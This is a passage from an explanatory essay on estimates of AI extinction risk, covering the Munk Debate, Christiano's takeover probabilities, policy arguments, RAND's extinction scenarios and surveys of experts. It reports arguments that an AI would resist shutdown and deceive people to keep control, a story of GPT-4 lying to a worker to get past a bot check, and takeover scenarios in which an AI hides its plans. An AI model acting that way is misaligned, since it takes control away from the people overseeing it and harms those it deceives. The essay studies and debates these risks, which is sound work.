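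Bengio relied on the argument Bostrom had made nine years earlier, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. He told The Hub that such a system might therefore try to control the people around it, perhaps by pleasing or deceiving them, even if it did not hate anyone. He also expected that if such systems became easy to obtain, somebody would almost certainly misuse them. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous in itself.

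By 2023, Bengio had been reading a few papers on AI safety for about a decade. He told The Hub that he felt he "should have been paying more attention", and that he had thought the problem through only in the previous few months. In an essay that August, he suggested that one reason researchers find this hard is that people want to believe their life's work is good for humanity. Asked by the BBC about his own work, he said he felt "lost". His estimate of the risk had probably risen a great deal, but much of the change came from taking seriously an argument that had been available for years.

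In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. He thought humanity had perhaps a 50% chance of fending off such an attack. If the second figure was 80%, the result is

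0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%.

If the second figure were exactly 50%, the result would be 12.5%. Bengio's estimate is more useful than a bare 20% because a critic can dispute each part of it. But he was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which some or most people might survive.

A month earlier, readers had mistakenly attributed a higher figure to Bengio. Von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) initially credited him with a 10% to 50% probability of existential catastrophe. A commenter, evidently Bengio, replied that this was an estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety.

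In October 2025 Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He was describing how much risk people should tolerate, not lowering his estimate to 1%.

### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by then, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Shane Legg, as well as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

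The Center named extinction because it thought experts had difficulty voicing concern about the most severe risks. In a short introduction, it said it also wanted to make widely known how many of them shared that concern. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when many researchers expressed such worries in private. If he was right, the concern had existed for some time before the statement made it public.

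The statement on extinction risk was short so that people who disagreed about details could all sign. Hendrycks said that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. Including a probability would have caused even more trouble, because the signatories' estimates differed widely. By the end of 2023, Hinton had given 10%, Bengio 20% and Hendrycks more than 80%. Because the statement gave no number, someone who thought the chance was 1% could also sign without exaggerating.

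The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how likely the signatories thought extinction was, but they show that hundreds of prominent people were willing to sign a statement that mentioned it. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter did not use the word. LeCun signed that letter but not the 2023 statement. Legg signed both, but he had already voiced his worry in 2011, so his 2023 signature did not indicate a new belief. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds before they signed in 2023.

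### LeCun and the turbojet

Two weeks after the statement appeared, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He explained his reasons more fully in his interview with The Hub.

LeCun considers AI safety an ordinary engineering problem. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had yet invented a design for either. He expects engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them on isolated computers where they can be switched off, and make them smarter only gradually, so that superintelligence would not appear by surprise.

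He also denies that intelligent beings naturally want to dominate others. Baboons and chimpanzees compete for rank because they evolved in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which are also intelligent, have no such desire. Engineers could leave that desire out of a machine. This is a good answer to people who assume that a clever machine must be power-hungry, but Bengio's argument requires only that the machine has a task to finish. To address that problem, LeCun proposed a design that would build safety constraints into the machine's objectives. He had not yet built it and said "we don't know if it works."

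LeCun thought people would not build AI if it proved impossible to make safe. In the 1950s, engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then abandoned them as too dangerous. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who is worried about extinction, disagreed in a comment on von Wendt's post. He argued that protection from extinction benefits everyone, so a company that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit and will spend too little. A nuclear-powered car would have been most dangerous to its buyers and the people living near it, so its makers had an obvious commercial reason to stop.

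LeCun agreed with the pessimists that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and said they would remain so if developers could reach human-level intelligence by making them bigger. He thought this would fail, so he was not worried, and he bet that such models would disappear within five years. They still dominated the field at the end of 2026, with about a year and a half of the bet left. If he loses it, by his own argument he would have reason to be more concerned.

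By April 2024, Yann LeCun had put the probability below 0.01% and called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after leaving Meta to found AMI Labs, he called any estimate a wild guess but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a weaker claim, since nuclear war is much more likely than such an asteroid strike. Both claims could be true, so the second is not evidence that he changed his mind.

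### Ng and Mitchell

Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, argued in 2023 that AI would help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to last another thousand years should want AI to go faster. In June he discussed the subject with Hinton, and both said afterwards that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change.

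Ng and Hinton continued to disagree. In October Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Ng may have been right about some companies, but their motives do not show whether the danger is real or explain why Hinton gave up his job.

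Ng also tested GPT-4 by giving it access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, telling it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointing out that humans were the main cause of them. The model never used the command, however he phrased the request, and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This was reasonable evidence against the old story of a machine that kills everybody by following an instruction literally. It could not show what a far more capable system would do if it understood what people wanted but had a different goal.

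Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who criticized AI Impacts' survey), thought the whole discussion rested on exaggeration. Her example was a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker online and lied to him to get past a test designed to keep out bots. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not access the web, and that a person had guided it with prompts, suggested using the worker, and typed everything in.

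She told The Hub that AI systems had no desires or agency of their own, and that they lacked the basic understanding people get from having bodies and acting in the world, much of which nobody writes down. The only scenario she found plausible was malicious people using AI to do harm, and she expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to keep that from becoming existential. She said AI might spread disinformation, increase bias and disrupt economies, and that calling it a threat to human existence could distract people from these harms and was also "great marketing" for companies.

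Mitchell's description of GPT-4 was fair, but it is a less useful guide to later systems. Companies now run AI agents that browse the web and carry out long tasks, and in 2026 Axios mentioned recent cases of agents acting "autonomously and maliciously". Axios noted in the same article that current systems were still not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Mitchell had said she could not predict what AI would be like in 500 years, so her confidence was about the near future. In September 2025 she was still criticizing journalists, including the columnist Thomas Friedman, for attributing more to AI systems than the evidence supported.

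### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates held its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) in front of a large audience in Toronto. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

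The motion did not specify how likely a danger has to be to count as a threat, or by when. Tegmark used this to make his side's claim easier to defend. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," he said, as quoted in *Munk debate on AI* (2025). He described three ways in which superhuman AI could end badly, and his opponents would have had to rule out all of them to defeat the motion on his terms. The AI might pursue goals that conflict with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down forests for money. Someone might order it to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that did not, until humans were neither in control nor needed.

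Krueger thought this was the right approach and that Tegmark and Bengio should have explained at the start how little they needed to prove. On stage, LeCun replied that the risk was "negligible" and compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. An asteroid strike is also an existential threat if any chance above zero counts, though few people would call it one in ordinary conversation. Tegmark thought the risk from AI was above 10%, according to von Wendt's summary, so he was defending a much weaker claim than he believed. Mitchell would not give a number for the risk from AI.

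Bengio argued that if LeCun was proposing ways to make AI safe, he must believe "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun considered the risk negligible because he expected engineers to deal with it, while Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that it would be dealt with. The motion could refer to the danger before or after such precautions, so the two men could have agreed about the engineering and still voted differently.

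LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. LeCun thought human-level AI was possible within the foreseeable future and that engineers would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it was too far off to take seriously. Von Wendt, who strongly favored the motion, suspected their disagreement helped their side because LeCun seemed moderate next to Mitchell.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The electronic voting system failed, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. An early count was 61% in favor and 39% against, and the published result was 64% to 36%. The side that gained support won, so the victory went to LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, even though nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

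The two votes measured only the net change in opinion, so they don't support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023) that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinion. If 20% had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the result would also have moved by three points. The movement may not have been real, and this is hard to check because nobody has published how many people replied to the email. With 1,000 randomly chosen voters each time, a gap of at least three points would appear by chance about one time in six. The first vote is more informative because it shows that two thirds of the people who bought tickets or tuned in accepted the motion before anyone had argued for it, though people who choose to spend an evening on this subject are not typical of the public.

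### Christiano's separate probabilities

Eight weeks before the debate, Paul Christiano had published a much clearer kind of statement. On April 27 he wrote a post, *My views on "doom"*, that replaced the even odds he had given on the podcast Bankless with separate probabilities for separate events. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, which also turned them into diagrams, lists the parts:

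| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons connected with AI, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
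| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

The three totals overlap, so adding them together would count some futures twice. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is already part of the 22%, for example. To get the 46%, Christiano added three outcomes that exclude one another:

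22% + 9% + 15% = 46%.

He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete, and he counted the ten years from when somebody builds it, so people who disagree about when that will happen can still compare their estimates with his. By "most humans" he meant more than half. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". Only his 15% estimate for a takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

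The post had little effect on the headlines. Six days later, Fortune (2023) still quoted the podcast remark and summarized it as a "non-zero chance" that AI could take control of humanity and even annihilate it.

Even Christiano never gave a separate probability that every human dies within the ten years. His post implies only that it was no higher than 20%. He labeled the 9% "additional extinction probability" when he added up the 46%, although he had defined it as the chance that most humans die. When a reader asked about this, he admitted that he had been imprecise.

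## The dispute over whether the numbers can guide policy

The people who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 wanted society to give AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, although they did not say how likely extinction was. The usual defense of this position goes roughly as follows:

1. The death of every human being would be an immense loss.
2. The chance that AI will cause it is above zero.
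3. People can do something to reduce that chance.
4. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average, where a 1% chance of a harm counts as one hundredth of that harm.

If all four premises are true, precautions can be worth a great deal even if AI will probably never wipe anyone out. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of

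0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives,

or roughly the population of Germany.

The 80 million is the expected number of deaths from the whole risk, not the number of lives a particular law or research program would save. A program that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives on average, and one that had no effect would save none. The third premise therefore matters as much as the second, but someone's p(doom) contains no information about it.

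### Pascal's mugging

A well-known objection concerns the fourth premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In one version, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10^20 people in another universe by magic if you refuse. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger can do this. The expected loss is still

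10^−12 × 10^20 = 10^8, or 100 million lives,

so the fourth premise implies that you should hand over the wallet. If you are more doubtful than that, the stranger can simply name a larger number. A rule that lets anyone rob you by inventing a big enough threat must be wrong somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where.

Some arguments about extinction do resemble Pascal's mugging. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, it is so large that even a tiny probability of extinction seems to outweigh every other concern.

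The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that the stated probabilities are not minuscule, so the argument works without counting future generations. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million living people. At 0.01%, which Yann LeCun considers too high, the expected loss would be 800,000. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 1% a year.

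This reply addresses the complaint that the probability is tiny, but not the complaint that somebody made it up. If a mugger threatened only the people in the room and claimed a 10% chance of carrying out the threat, the probability would no longer be tiny, but you would still want to know where the 10% came from.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on these forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They objected to governments using the forecasts, but not to people making them or companies using them, because governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict what people may do. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would greatly harm the people who benefit from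 them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a government could not justify that harm with a number that nobody could explain.

They considered three ways a forecaster might persuade a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does. They thought human extinction by AI had no such reference class. The extinction of animal species, which Freitas-Groff used, does not show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the people AI has already killed would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low figure, but only for present technology, which is not what people are worried about.

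The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, even though no human has seen a catastrophic impact. Astronomers know how often small asteroids strike and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

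A calculation can look like a theory without being one. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into four questions: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether goals that start out right later go wrong and cannot be corrected. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to each gets

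0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

This is close to Yoshua Bengio's 20%. But if the same person answers 50% to each of Joseph Carlsmith's six premises, the result is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The person knows the same amount in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how somebody divided the question.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. In September 2026, Axios was still quoting the objection that people who state a p(doom) are "just giving you their gut feeling."

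### Can anyone check the forecasters?

People often trust a forecaster who has been right before, even without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record cannot justify that trust when the forecast is about AI extinction. In their view, skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings, and AI extinction is about as far removed from the questions on which forecasters earned their records.

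They also argue that ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is better, but the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by very little. With a common scoring method, each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F could be 95% sure of having the higher score.

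This example overstates the problem. The total is so large because F and G answer different questions, mostly about events that are not rare, and luck on those events hides the difference between the two. A test could use only rare events. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the probability that none of them happened would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a few hundred forecasts could cast serious doubt on G. Such a test could show whether people exaggerate rare dangers in general, but not whether they exaggerate this one, so the first objection still stands.

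Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some safety circles, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. One scoring method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but leave them out because the people who want restrictions are the ones citing high numbers.

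They advise governments to ignore surveys that merely collect researchers' numbers, and to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They would still let officials use forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

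### Declining to estimate is still a choice

In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be so sure of this last point. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary. He agreed that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

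Englander is right that a government that leaves AI unrestricted has also made a decision, and that this decision is sensible only if the risk is low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a free society should put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. That is a reasonable political principle about who should get the benefit of the doubt, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is small.

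Officials may not need a precise probability anyway. A commenter on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision. Suppose that a government values each life at $1 million, which is less than many rich countries do. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion, leaving aside future generations. Now consider two measures:

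- A $100 billion research program would remove a tenth of the risk. It is worth the money if the risk is above 0.0125%.
- A worldwide ban on advanced AI would remove all the risk but sacrifice benefits worth $100 trillion, or roughly a year of the world's output. It is worth the cost if the risk is above 1.25%.

The tournament's AI experts, whose median estimate was 3%, would support both measures. The superforecasters, at 0.38%, would support the research program and oppose the ban. LeCun, at less than 0.01%, would oppose both. The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups would disagree only about the ban, so unreliable estimates do the most harm when the proposed measure is drastic.

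The example also assumes that somebody knows how much each measure would reduce the risk. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this was the real difficulty. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such starting point, because companies already try to make their products do what customers want. Paul Christiano had the same difficulty estimating how likely a takeover would be if nobody tried to prevent it.

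*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the numbers on different grounds. It argues that stated probabilities about AI progress let others track who is usually right, and that they can supplement other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. This is a good reason to prefer "10%" to "a serious risk" in an argument, but a weaker reason to trust the 10%, since the tournament found no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

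### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers, proposed asking for more than one number. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star. But you have definite evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence in favor amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls "Belief". You can rule out only the two blank sides, so a star remains possible on 4/6, which he calls "Plausibility". The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know.

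Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% could mean very different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of it for catastrophe and 75% against. The other might know almost nothing, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and the remaining 99.6% unknown. Both arrive at 25% because a quarter of the evidence they have is for catastrophe. Plausibility, which counts everything except the evidence against, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

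These are good questions, but the answers would still be guesses, as Lohn admits. A high Plausibility is also not enough to decide what to do. A person with no evidence about an invented danger must give it a Plausibility of 100%, so a government that acted on Plausibility alone could easily be exploited by anyone who made up a threat, as in the Pascal's mugger problem.

### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

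Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, doubted that such probabilities were useful. They instead examined whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer says they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by working through three ways AI might cause extinction.

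Nuclear war might kill billions, but some people would probably survive. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places that would burn best, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The team considered disease a more plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of germs that killed nearly everyone infected. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

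Climate change caused by carbon dioxide would also leave survivors, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would still have to hide the factories from international monitors.

So the team did not confirm its hypothesis. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it was "not absurd" to think AI could do it. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help, keep its plans secret, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thought somebody might build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development because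 people greatly value its benefits. He recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, controlling the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that a superintelligence need not restrict itself to the three methods RAND had considered. It also argued that an AI would first take control of the world, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. Once in control, the group argued, an AI could kill everyone by any method and take as long as it needed.

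The point about the order of events is good, since most of the obstacles Vermeer describes come from people resisting or hiding. But the Dutch example is better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction, because most of the Dutch survived the occupation. The argument still needs a reason why an AI that already had control would kill everybody. One reader asked for a single concrete method that RAND had missed, and the reply was again about how much easier killing becomes after a takeover.

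Vermeer's four requirements also suggest ways people could intervene, such as securing chemical plants. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), philosophers examine a general version of this idea, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". The argument is most convincing if the AI's plan is slow and visible, and least convincing if the AI is good at hiding what it does.

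### Are the skeptics just uninformed?

Severin Field examined whether experts disagree because they know different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety. Field asked them how well they knew certain technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

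The answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlapped, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated.

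Respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the term for Nick Bostrom's argument about why an AI would resist being switched off, and some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

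Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the survey cannot show it, or show that the worried experts are right. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. Similarly, a survey would probably find that people who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it. A skeptic could also argue that some concern comes from not knowing ordinary machine learning, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it.

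The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23. Some of it may be due to the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Field included a small experiment that comes closer to testing whether information changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and no passage had a clearly different effect from the others. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, and a few minutes' reading teaches people little about a field, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

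### How much risk is worth taking?

Even if everyone agreed on the probability, they would still have to decide whether the benefits of AI were worth the risk. The economists Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who makes this choice for all humanity. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year forever. If AI takes over and has the right goals, growth rises to perhaps 30% a year. If its goals are wrong, everyone dies at once. The planner values well-being 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

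The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for well-being:

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

Here *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, so each doubling of *C* adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When *θ* is above 1, well-being can never exceed 1/(*θ* − 1). People already near that limit would gain little from becoming richer but could lose almost everything.

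The planner accepts the gamble if the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the rich future is greater than the value of the ordinary one. The middle column shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept:

| *θ* | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if people now consume 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
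| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

(The text of the paper gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but the paper's table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of *θ* above 1, which most studies of individual behavior support, and conclude that the planner would tolerate almost no risk. But their results hold only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on $1. Such people are already so close to the limit that growth is nearly worthless to them. The last column repeats the calculation with a more realistic multiple of 50. With *θ* at 1.5, this change would lead a planner who put the risk at 5% to build the AI instead of refusing.

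The 3% discount also means that, with *θ* at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because a year of life then counts for only 0.28% as much as a year now. Many people who worry about extinction would reject this, since they think future people matter as much as present ones.

Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion, which depends less on the assumptions, is that the world should spend much more on making AI safe. Even a planner who would gamble at 45% would first pay a lot to reduce the risk. They also doubt that anyone like their planner will make the decision. It will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who may be much more willing to take risks than the people they affect.

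### Studies of the debate itself

Some scholars have studied how people talk about extinction, and what that talk does, rather than estimate the risk. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) examine what they call the Existential Threat Argument, the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible or even inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if nobody controls it. They treat the argument as part of the hype around AI and judge it by three claims that, according to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a speaker implicitly makes: that the statement is true, that the speaker sincerely means it, and that it is right to say it in the circumstances.

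Critics of the warnings often treat the standards as one, but only the first concerns whether AI is dangerous. Andrew Ng's charge that companies encouraged fear to win regulation, for example, falls under the second, and a sincere researcher could still be wrong.

The third standard matters because warnings have consequences whether or not they are accurate. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI already affects who has power and leads to policies that are hard to reverse. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat study public statements by influential technology commentators and treat AI as a political idea that people use to mobilize others. Their title fits confident prophecies of doom or salvation better than it fits a researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction, since that researcher thinks survival is much more likely. But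 an audience can easily assume that a precise number is well supported.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a study led by their Princeton colleague Shazeda Ahmed, who describes AI safety as a close community that builds itself partly through producing knowledge together. They think this helps explain why the community gives forecasts so much weight, while most scientists rely more on practices such as peer review. They also caution against rejecting an idea just because it comes from outside conventional science. The study helps explain how a p(doom) of 20% can come to seem normal within a group, which is a reason to look for evidence from outside the group before relying on that figure.

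*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised the following September, is a larger analysis of the arguments people give for their views. It used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The models listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find where the two conflicted.

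Disagreements most often stemmed from claims about cause and effect (40%), followed by forecasts (26%), current facts (19%) and values (11%). The rest concerned definitions. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AI systems could contain the damage if a bad one got loose.

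The percentages are less reliable than they look. The thousands of pairs behind them are combinations of just 193 conclusions, all by people one podcaster chose to invite. The distinction between a forecast and a causal claim is also unclear. However, two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The broad result also agrees with a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, where months of discussion traced the dispute mainly to different expectations about how the world works.

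Koçak and colleagues think this leaves room for progress, because research can narrow disagreements about causes and time will show which forecasts were right. For forecasts of extinction, that may come too late to be useful. Koçak and colleagues' finding about values also applies to the question of what AI will do, and the guests might have divided differently over what governments should do about it. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model is certain of every fact in the model, but would accept a 45% risk of extinction or refuse a 1% risk depending only on how much it valued becoming richer.

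## Odds stated from inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide how much risk humanity takes with AI. Several of those company heads have said in public how likely they think a disaster is:

| Date | Who | Estimate | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | None | "Lights out for all of us" |
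| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | AI going wrong |
| October 2023 | Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilization |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | 10% to 20% | AI ending humanity |
| June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "Pretty high" | The risk before people respond to it |
| July 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "Non-zero" | p(doom), without a definition |
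| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Musk is the only person in the table who gave a numerical probability for the end of humanity. Altman's remark, reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023), described a worst case that sounds like extinction, but he did not estimate how likely it was. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he added that he could clearly see how accidental misuse might happen, and that he wanted much more work on safety and alignment.

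Amodei's estimates cover more than extinction, including many outcomes that most people might survive. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well, with a 10% or 20% risk that they would not. On the Logan Bartlett Show that October, he raised the top of the range to 25% and said he was counting AI systems going wrong by themselves, people or governments misusing them, and AI provoking conflict between countries.

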